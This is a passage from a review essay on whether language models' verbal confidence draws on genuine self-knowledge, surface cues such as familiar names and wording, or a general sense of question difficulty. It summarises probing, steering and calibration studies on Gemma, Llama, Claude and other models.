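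*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, offers broader evidence that models' reports about themselves can depend on the internal states they describe. It uses concept injection, a form of steering in which the researcher adds the activation pattern for a known concept and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. With a pattern derived from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the pattern had affected its written output, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. But a model that can notice an inserted pattern may not be able to judge its own uncertainty,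 and the experiment does not show what a model normally relies on when someone asks how sure it is.

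## The view that models judge by surface cues

The text that language models learn from contains many signs of what people find hard. Forum posters admit that they are guessing, textbooks put the hardest exercises at the end of the chapter, and encyclopaedias give a famous battle several pages and an obscure one two lines. A model that has learned these patterns might state 99% confidence for the capital of France and 60% for the capital of a minor medieval duchy without using information about its internal state. A well-read person who had never seen the model's answers would probably give similar figures.

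The best argument for this view comes from how models are trained. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text that other people wrote. Any doubt in that text is the writer's, so the model predicts it best by working out how hard the subject is and who is writing. Nothing at this stage rewards the model for tying the word "unsure" to its own chance of being right. The later training that turns a model into an assistant could create that link, but it could equally teach the model to sound confident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushed stated confidence even closer to certainty.

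If models judge by surface cues, changing a cue should change their stated confidence even when accuracy stays the same. Swapping a right answer for an equally plausible wrong one should have little effect on that confidence.

### Familiar names and topics

A model can usually answer more questions about a famous person than an obscure one, so the name in a question is a good clue to whether the model can answer it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that Google's Gemma 2 models have an internal detector for whether they can recall facts about a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right,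 and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active on known names of all four kinds, and others on unknown ones.

When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma declined to answer questions about familiar entities. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found these features in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, so the assistant training seems to have reused an existing detector.

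In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. Claude answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

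The circuit can also produce a confident mistake. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model recognises Karpathy's name well enough to suppress the default refusal, but can't recall which papers are his, so it produces the most plausible title it can. Reder and Ritter's subjects made the same kind of mistake with familiar numbers.

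Both studies measured whether the model answers or declines, and neither collected a numerical confidence rating. The same features could easily influence stated confidence too, but that would have to be tested separately.

It is debatable whether a familiarity detector is a heuristic or a crude form of self-knowledge. Anyone can see that Michael Jordan is famous, but how familiar his name is to a model depends on that model's training. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what Gemma could recall, not by fame. In Koriat's terms, familiarity is therefore closer to a private cue. At least when the model says that it doesn't know someone, its report also seems to meet Comșa and Shanahan's lower standard for introspection, because an internal state that tracks the model's knowledge causes the report.

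The stricter standard is harder to meet, because an outsider could estimate familiarity from how often a name appears on the web. A useful test would use people whose fame doesn't match how much the model knows about them, such as a minor local politician whose biography happened to be in the training data many times. If the detector still worked on these names, it would carry information that fame alone does not provide. Even then, that information would be about the person and not about a particular fact, and the Karpathy answer got a particular fact wrong.

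Topic is a broader cue of the same sort. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. He sorted the questions into six domains of 250 each and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each question. He measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones within each domain.

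| Domain | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

These scores are evidence against the simplest version of the topic cue, in which a model sets its confidence by these six domains alone. Such a model would give the same confidence to every question within a domain and score 0.5 in all of them, and the averages are well above that. But each domain contains several subjects, so a model could still raise its score by telling the easier subjects from the harder ones. The atlas shows where confidence is informative, but it can't show that the topic causes confidence to be high or low.

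Only the extremes of the ranking are reliable. Applied questions came first in all 500 of Cacioli's resamplings of the data, while the middle domains were statistically indistinguishable. The profiles of single models are much less reliable. When he randomly split the questions in half and computed each model's six scores on each half, the typical correlation between the two profiles was only 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, but he presents such contrasts as exploratory.

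He also had to withdraw the profile of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B from the first version of the atlas. The software had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in the reply, and this accounted for 980 of the model's 1,500 values. With those defaults included, the model's confidence seemed to barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 questions with genuine replies, the AUROC was 0.800.

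### How plausible the answer looks

A wrong answer can look right because it is the right kind of answer, such as a year in the correct century or a well-known author for a well-known book. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a problem that Xiong and colleagues reported: a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%, so at least one of those figures must be badly wrong.

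Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute this to suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt makes it more willing to accept the claim. A model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. To correct for this, they have the model rate several rival answers and, if the ratings add up to more than 100%, divide each by the total. In this example the ratings add up to 120%, so each falls to 50%.

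They tested the idea with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, each with ten candidate answers. They asked the model whether each candidate was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. The total confidence across the ten candidates was higher, by both mean and median, on questions the model got wrong than on ones it got right. This fits the suggestibility account, since a model that recognised its ignorance would rate all the candidates low. On some of the questions it got wrong, however, Qwen's total was near zero, as it would be if the model had recognised its ignorance.

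The model's preferred answer also depended on how the researchers measured preference. Its most likely answer was also its highest-rated answer on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Rating an answer therefore involves more than rereading the probabilities that produced it, as the second-order account holds, but the extra factor may be how plausible the answer seems.

An experiment with GPT-4o suggests that producing an answer can inflate confidence in the same way. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave the model ten questions at a time. In one condition, it answered them and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in a separate prompt. On 100 questions from a set of ordinary search queries, the condition made little difference. The average estimate was 78% with answers and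 75% without, and accuracy was 74%. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, the estimate was 78% with answers but only 25% without, and accuracy was 36% either way. GPT-4o could tell from the questions alone that the second set was hard, but this apparently stopped affecting its estimate once it had written ten plausible answers.

### Whether the answer matters at all

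Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, make the stronger claim that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. (The name stands for answer-dependent verbalized confidence estimation, the training method they propose to fix this.) For each question, they collected several different answers, placed each after the question, and recorded the probability the model gave to every possible confidence rating. They then compared the resulting distributions for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap.

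In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs scored close to zero, with a long tail of larger values. Seo, Lim and Kim treat scores up to 0.1 as similar, which is a generous threshold. Suppose a model gives the top rating of 9 a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.6 after another, and gives the remaining probability to a rating of 5. The divergence is only 0.06, so the pair counts as similar, although the probability of the top rating has fallen by a third.

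The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. The researchers paired answers that differed in content, whether or not either was correct. On a question with four options, three of the six possible pairs contain two wrong answers, and a model with perfect self-knowledge should give both low confidence. Many of the near-zero scores could therefore come from a model that evaluates the answer carefully.

Their masking test is more convincing. They replaced the answer with meaningless padding of the same length, and the untrained models still gave mostly high ratings. Telling a model to consider its answer barely helped. On trivia questions, it raised Gemma 2's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.54.

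Their training method worked much better. It teaches the model to rate a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question, so cues in the question can't help. After training on one to two thousand examples, Gemma 2's AUROC on trivia rose to 0.77, and masking the answer now lowered the rating. The model evidently had information about its answers that it had not used in its original ratings. But ConfTuner, an older method that trains ratings against right and wrong outcomes without contrasting two answers, reached 0.83 with the same model and questions, so the gain on trivia does not by itself show that ignoring the answer was the main fault.

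The claim of near-independence conflicts with Kumaran and colleagues' causal evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores a signal just after its answer and uses it to rate its confidence. Differences between the models may partly explain the conflict. The three models in *ADVICE* had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their AUROCs before training were between 0.50 and 0.56, so their ratings contained almost no information about correctness. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were considerably more informative. The prompts also differ, since Kumaran and colleagues explicitly showed the model the earlier answer and asked it to rate that answer. Nobody can tell which difference matters until someone runs both sets of tests on the same models.

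The two findings could also be compatible if ratings depend more on whether the model has given an answer than on whether that answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of components that inflate stated confidence. When the researchers substituted different answers, these components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely in the same way whether it was right or wrong. That would also explain why GPT-4o's estimate for the hard questions was so much higher after it had answered them.

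### Wording, length and vocabulary

The form of a question can predict whether a model will answer correctly, without any knowledge of the question's content. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) report in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that Llama 3 8B got 73% of yes/no questions right in one dataset, but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right. A model that had learned to be more confident about questions beginning with "Is" or "Did" would seem to know something about its own abilities, even if it was using only the form of the question.

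Length affects the token probabilities that researchers compare with stated confidence. Seo, Lee and Yeo give the example of a model that is asked who Obama is and answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The first few tokens have a probability close to zero, but by "Philosopher" the probability is close to its maximum, because the preceding words make the next one easy to predict. The average over the whole answer is therefore higher than it would be for a short wrong answer. If stated confidence also rose with length, the two measures would agree for a reason unrelated to knowledge.

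Some wording is legitimate evidence about the answer. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional case descriptions in which a patient's memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. He varied how strongly the details favoured one diagnosis, and in some cases added conflicting details or left out useful ones. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was more confident when the evidence was strong and less confident when details were missing. This is sensible, but a reader who simply counted the clues in the text could do the same.

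The cases with moderate, conflicting evidence show the limits of counting clues. When the intended diagnosis was depression, the model was right on all nine trials, with an average confidence of 75.6%. When it was Alzheimer-type decline, the model was right on only four of nine, with an average confidence of 72.8%, although the descriptions were about equally ambiguous. Across the whole test, the model was still more confident when it was right, even after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence and the prompt format, so the clues he counted do not fully explain the difference. This was a pilot study, with 135 trials on one small model.

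Seo, Lim and Kim also estimated how much each token in the prompt contributed to Gemma 2's rating. In the example they print, the ten most influential tokens before training included "user", "Provide" and "only", which come from the template and instructions, but none from the answer. Their method, integrated gradients, measures how sensitive the output is to each token as the input changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. Tokens that open every prompt can score highly because the model can't function without them, so a high score doesn't show that a token is a cue to difficulty. None of these studies changed only the length or vocabulary of a question and measured the effect on stated confidence.

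### The role the model plays

Xu and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at school, college and expert level. They told each model to play an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The model then estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, and answered them in a separate prompt.

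All three models gave higher estimates as an expert and lower ones as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers measured the shift by comparing overconfidence in the role with overconfidence outside it. For example, if a model estimates 60% as itself and 80% as an expert, but gets 60% right both times, the role has raised its overconfidence from 0 to 20 points.

The researchers then varied the persona's race, gender and age. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every demographic role, and more so when playing a woman than a man or a non-binary person. They were also more underconfident when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than people in between. GPT-4o's estimates barely changed. The paper contradicts itself on race. Its introduction lists an Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its results section describes Llama as especially underconfident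 in that role, and its conclusion is consistent with the results. The finding on race is best left aside until the researchers clear this up.

The study shows that a stereotype in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its performance, as the surface-cue view predicts. It is weaker evidence about what models do when nobody assigns them a role. A model told to be a layman may reasonably estimate how many questions a layman would get right, and 40% could be a good estimate. If so, the model's mistake is that it then answers like an expert, which is a failure to play the role rather than a failure of self-assessment. The demographic results are harder to explain this way, since a person's gender doesn't indicate how many physics questions they can answer.

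A subtler cue is who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by placing the same answer in either the model's own message or the user's, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. It measures confidence as a percentage, as a phrase, and as the probability of "true", and finds that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own. The answer's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, so any difference in confidence between the two conditions has to come from how the conversation presents it.

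### How much the question alone gives away

Surface cues can be subtle, so removing them one at a time may never remove them all. Seo, Lee and Yeo instead estimate their combined effect with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They apply it to probes that use a model's activations before it answers to predict whether it will be right. Researchers often take the success of such probes as a sign that the model has some awareness of what it knows.

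The researchers record whether Llama 3 answers each question correctly, then train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict this from Llama's activations just before the answer. They train a second classifier of the same design to predict Llama's success from Sentence-BERT's representation of the question. Sentence-BERT is a separate network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than the smaller Llama, so it should store very few facts, and it has no access to Llama's state. The second classifier's score is the AQE. The researchers subtract it from the first classifier's score and attribute the difference to the model's awareness of itself.

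Their clearest results come from ParaRel, a set of factual questions built from templates such as "Which field does [person] work in?" They tested the classifiers on the kinds of question used in training and on new kinds.

| Model | Test questions | AUROC from Llama's activations | AUROC from the question alone (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Familiar kinds | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
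| Llama 3 8B | New kinds | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3 70B | Familiar kinds | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3 70B | New kinds | 0.687 | 0.533 | 0.154 |

On familiar kinds of question, a probe of Llama 3 8B's activations reaches an AUROC of 0.888, while a tiny network given only the question reaches 0.826. Since chance is 0.5, the question alone accounts for about 84% (0.326 out of 0.388) of Llama's apparent ability to recognize what it knows. On new kinds of question, the probe does much worse, but the question alone accounts for only about 37% of the apparent ability that remains.

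Faulty answer keys are one reason why the question alone is so useful for predicting whether an answer will be marked correct. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Correct answers to questions of this type are often marked wrong, so a classifier can learn to predict failure from the question template. Another reason is that Llama is better at some topics than others.

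The subtraction separates the two sources only roughly. If Llama's activations contain a signal that it is weak on a topic, and Sentence-BERT can predict the same weakness from the question, AQE attributes all of that signal to the question. The measure can therefore remove real self-knowledge along with the shortcuts, and it can also leave some shortcuts in. A network as small as Sentence-BERT probably encodes little about which people are famous, so a probe that relied on familiar names would keep much of its advantage. An outside model with more knowledge might reduce that advantage, especially if the same questions tend to be hard for different models, as the difficulty axis shared by 20 models in later work suggests.

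A simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on the new questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. The AUROC was 0.692 on familiar kinds of question and 0.731 on new ones. These probabilities contain little information about the topic, which may be why they also worked on new kinds of question. A model reading its own uncertainty could use this sort of signal, but the researchers never asked Llama how sure it was.

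## The view that models use a general idea of difficulty

On the third view, a model estimates how hard a question is as it reads it, and that estimate shapes the confidence it states. An experienced examiner can similarly judge how hard a question will be for students they have never met. Because the estimate combines many features of the question, it should still work when the wording or topic changes, while a surface cue may fail. If the estimate reflects the question rather than the model, as Kadavath and colleagues suspected of their trained models, it should be much the same for any model that reads the question.

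Suppose a user gives a model two questions. One asks it to add twenty three-digit numbers, which takes several lines to write out but needs only routine arithmetic. The other asks, in a single short sentence, when a minor Victorian organist was born. This particular model gets such sums right 60% of the time. It also happens to know the organist's birth year, because his biography appeared many times in its training text. The three views might then predict these figures:

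| Basis of the stated confidence | Long sum | Organist's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | 60% | 95% |
| Surface cues, with length as the main cue | 50% | 90% |
| A general idea of difficulty | 90% | 20% |

If models use a general idea of difficulty, they should be more confident about the sum than about the organist, because most solvers can add and few have heard of the organist. The other two views predict the opposite order. Adding a few sentences of harmless padding around the sum would lower the model's confidence only if it judges by length. A second model that had never come across the organist should state low confidence if it reads its own uncertainty, but the same confidence as the first model if it judges by length or general difficulty. If the main cue were an unfamiliar name, it would also predict low confidence about the organist. An obscure question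 about Einstein would be more useful in that case, because it pairs a familiar name with an unfamiliar answer.

Three questions would help distinguish a general estimate of difficulty from other explanations of stated confidence. Does the estimate carry over to new topics and wordings, where particular cues no longer apply? Does it track how hard people find a question, or how often this model gets it wrong? Does changing the estimate change the stated confidence?

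### Predicting success from the question alone

The evidence on transfer comes mostly from probes that read a model's activations before it has written any of its answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer. They then averaged the activations over the questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction" w. A new question with activations h gets the score

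score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. In two dimensions, if the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, the midpoint would be (2, 1), and a question at (2.8, 4) would score 0.8. Only the position along the line between the averages counts.

The researchers found the direction on trivia questions and tried it on five other sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict each model's success from a numerical summary of the question's text, which came from a separate OpenAI network. They also asked each model for its confidence as a percentage. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs come to:

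| Test questions | Correctness direction | Question text alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Country of a city | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth year of a notable person | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text alone predicted success slightly better than the activations did, as Seo, Lee and Yeo's similar test would suggest. The activations predicted better only on new kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the text classifier had learned quirks of the trivia set, while the activations contain a more general signal about what the model can do. The arithmetic comparison is a little unfair to the text classifier, because training only on trivia wouldn't teach it which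 sums are hard. Still, a direction learned from trivia that also separates easy sums from hard ones is good evidence for something broader than a topic cue.

The direction learned from factual questions did not carry over to the word problems in GSM8K. It was close to chance for every model, and more training data did not help. A direction learned from GSM8K itself worked reasonably well. So the models do have some signal about which word problems they will solve, but it lies along a different direction from the one for facts, which means they don't compute a single scale of difficulty that covers both.

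Transfer among the factual sets was also inconsistent. Directions learned from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to each other, except those for cities and notable people, and the researchers suspect that some had picked up cues specific to one dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes that read finished answers. A probe trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91, which could mean that the datasets share a signal or that the probe had learned to combine several separate ones.

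Among the birth-year questions, Mistral 7B's right answers with the highest scores along the direction were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne also scored highly, but the model put his birth in 1892, ten years late. The direction could produce this pattern by reflecting how well known someone is, or a general sense that famous authors are easy to date. Neither would involve checking whether the model knows the particular date.

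One result does connect the direction to what models say. Some models replied "I don't know" despite prompt instructions to answer, and the questions where they did so scored even lower along the direction than the ones they answered wrongly.

### The same problem in other words

Translating a problem changes nearly every word without changing the problem, so it is a severe test of whether a model's representation of difficulty depends on wording. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), contests for school students, into 20 languages. Each problem has a difficulty score estimated from how students did on it. The researchers trained probes to predict this score on problems in one language and tested them on unseen problems in another.

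In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual rankings of difficulty had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Probes tested in the language they were trained on worked best near the last of the model's 32 layers, while probes tested in another language worked best around the middle. The correlation for a late-layer probe fell by about 0.18 when it was applied to another language. Civelli and colleagues infer that the model first forms a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later makes it language-specific.

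That rules out English vocabulary as the whole explanation. Models could still be using other cues in the text, since numerals and formulas look much the same in Swahili as in English, and a problem full of nested exponents looks hard in both. Vocabulary is also a good guide to difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of AMC problems in English from the words alone, weighting each by how distinctive it was, and got a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with only 0.15 for length.

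### Hard for people or hard for the model

A probe that predicts difficulty could be detecting an estimate of how hard a problem is for people or of how hard it is for this model. These differ often enough to matter, because models solve some problems that most people can't and fail at others that people find trivial.

An early comparison, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), covered 60 models. The best probe for human difficulty reached a correlation of 0.88 on AMC problems, while the best probe for difficulty as measured by other language models' failures reached 0.58 on GSM8K. The different questions could account for some of the gap, since GSM8K's school word problems may vary less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank.

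Lugoloobi and colleagues removed that problem by using the same AMC questions to train two sets of probes, one to predict students' difficulty scores and the other to predict how often the model solved each question. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, has three settings for how long it reasons.

| Model | Human difficulty, from activations | Human difficulty, from words | Own success rate, from activations | Own success rate, from words |
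|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

For every model, probes of its activations predict what students find hard better than they predict what the model will get wrong. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that models have an idea of difficulty that isn't about themselves. The size of the gap is less reliable. GPT-OSS made only five attempts per problem, so its estimated success rate could take just six values, and a model that solves most problems will have many ties at five out of five, which no probe can rank. The Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem, though, and the gap is still more than 0.2.

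The activations also contain information specific to the model. Probes trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the human scores did, at every reasoning setting. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. But the length of its reasoning still tracked human difficulty, even on problems it reliably solved.

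Lugoloobi and Russell found a similar difference while training a small Qwen model on mathematics. As the model improved, the probe for human difficulty held steady or got better, but the probe based on other models' failures got worse, by up to half in some layers. That makes sense if the human scores reflect a stable property of the problems.

Difficulty can also mean the share of other models that fail a question, which only loosely tracks how hard the question is for humans. Bao and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.54 on AMC problems and 0.35 on another set of competition mathematics problems. Even among problems that a model had answered correctly, the more its answer changed when they reworded the problem, the more of the other models tended to have failed it (a correlation of 0.55 on AMC problems and 0.42 on the other set).

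This last result makes the general-difficulty view hard to test by correlation. A model that had no idea of difficulty and relied only on how unstable its own answers were would still state lower confidence on problems that other models find hard. Some of the evidence that models estimate difficulty could therefore be evidence that they detect their own instability, and evidence for the latter could equally reflect a difficulty estimate. The same ambiguity arises when a probe on one model predicts another model's errors, and when human difficulty ratings predict whether a model delegates a question.

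Models are much worse at describing difficulty than these probes suggest. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, each model rated the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models identified the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their own success rates.

### The solvability axis

In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate a model's "solvability belief", its internal estimate of whether it will solve a problem, by first removing the obvious cues. They began with 3,000 reasoning problems that the model had either solved or failed. They dropped problems with telltale formats, such as true-or-false questions, and balanced the topics between the solved and failed groups. They then matched the groups for length, which left 423 problems in each.

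A probe on the remaining problems was right about 74% of the time at the last token of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. A tenth of the way through the prompt, it was right only 54% of the time. More complicated probes did no better. So the model still has some estimate of its success when topic and length can't be used to predict it. The simpler cue accounts don't predict this, although the matching doesn't rule out subtler cues, such as the size of the numbers.

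The researchers then steered the model along the probe's direction. On hard maths problems that the model had been failing, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. Logic puzzles, coding and planning gave the same result, and so did steering in the opposite direction on problems the model could solve.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief does not influence performance, and they explain this by the geometry of the model's activations. They use the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to measure how many directions the activations effectively vary in, where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. It was 34 to 44 at the end of the prompt and 16 to 18 during the reasoning. In their account, nudging the activations in the higher-dimensional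 space at the end of the prompt has too weak an effect to redirect the lower-dimensional process of solving the problem.

The jump from 0.04 to 0.97 may reflect a change in the probe's output without a change in anything that functions as a belief. The probe computes its probability from the score h · d + b, where d is the direction and b is a constant. Adding αd to the activations raises that score by α‖d‖², so if the probe is applied to the same layer that the researchers changed, a large enough α will flip its output whether or not the model uses d. The geometry doesn't settle this either, since a signal in a large space can easily control a process in a small one.

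The estimate may still play a part in stated confidence. Convincing someone that an exam will be easy doesn't teach them the material, but it does change how well they say they expect to do. Measuring accuracy can't test for this effect, and the researchers never asked the steered models how sure they were. They also derived a separate direction for each dataset, so the steering results don't show that one direction covers all four kinds of problem.

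### Whether the stated number uses it

The main objection to this view is that a probe can detect difficulty in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to state its confidence. Similarly, probes could predict Gemma's upcoming rating from a token that had no effect on that rating.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Civelli and colleagues, and Lugoloobi and colleagues only decode signals from inside the model. Cho and colleagues intervened, but on a signal of whether a finished answer is correct, and the outcome they measured was false answers. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further than decoding by setting the output of all but one attention head to zero and reading a difficulty probe again, but this measures each head's contribution to the probe, not to what the model says.

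Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B along its human-difficulty direction. Pushing towards "easy" raised its accuracy on competition problems, shortened its answers and led it to write more Python code. Pushing towards "hard" mostly did the opposite, though the mildest setting gave a small gain on hard problems. In their printed example, the unsteered model repeats one meaningless word until it runs out of space, while the steered one solves the problem. Much of the gain may come from preventing such breakdowns, which wouldn't require the direction to represent difficulty. A natural check is to steer with equal force in a random direction. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) did this with a larger model on coding problems and found that the difficulty direction had no more effect than the random one.

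Such a null result is also hard to interpret, because a difficulty estimate could influence a model through a direction that the best probe misses. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that best separate two classes are often poor for steering. In a Gemma model, a direction that barely distinguished true statements from false ones (AUROC 0.60) still changed the model's behaviour.

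Two other studies changed what models say about their chances of success by steering something other than difficulty. *The Value Axis* (2026) steered Qwen3 along a direction for whether its work is on the right track and asked it to judge 400 unfinished solutions to competition problems. Positive steering made it answer "yes" more often when asked if the solution would be correct. The same steering made "yes" less common when the researchers inverted the question, so it didn't just make the model more likely to agree. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* steered along a direction built from stated confidence itself.

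| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Expected success | Accuracy | None |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Human difficulty | Accuracy, length, use of code | Changed |
| *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* | Difficulty | Length and internal path of the reasoning | Same as random steering |
| *The Value Axis* | Whether the work is on track | Yes/no judgement of success | Changed |
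| *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* | Stated confidence | Stated confidence | Changed |

This view lacks an experiment that changes difficulty and measures stated confidence. Without one, we can only check whether confidence follows difficulty as the view predicts, and on the whole it doesn't follow it closely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, because difficulty affects their accuracy more than their confidence. Xu and colleagues found the three models they tested even less sensitive to difficulty than people. Stated confidence was also far worse than the correctness direction at predicting success on trivia (0.57 against 0.78). *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in six models, though in its data Llama 3 8B's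 stated confidence, given after its answer, did about as well as the paper's best classifier.

Timing may explain part of this. A difficulty estimate is available once the model has read the question, so it should matter most when the model rates its confidence before answering. GPT-4o's forecasts fit that pattern, since they were lower for hard questions only when it hadn't yet answered them. Kumaran and colleagues' result also fits, since steering Gemma just before the answer didn't change its later rating. A difficulty estimate formed from the question seems to contribute little on its own once the model has answered. A direct test would be to steer the human-difficulty direction while a model reads the question, then ask for its confidence either before or after it answers.

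## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than an outsider can

To show privileged access, a model has to predict its own errors better than an outsider can. Raw scores can't show whether it does, because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
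| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

An outsider who has seen B's results but knows nothing about A could guess that A is right on exactly the questions B gets right. That guess is correct on 80 of the 100 questions. Its AUROC is about 0.79, because it gives the higher score to 50 of A's 60 right answers and to only 10 of A's 40 wrong ones. But on the 20 disputed questions, where only one model is right, the guess is always wrong.

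Now suppose A predicts its own results, and is correct on 66 of the 80 questions where the models agree and 14 of the 20 where they don't. Its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as the outsider's. But it does far better than the outsider on the 20 questions where the models disagree, where B's results don't help.

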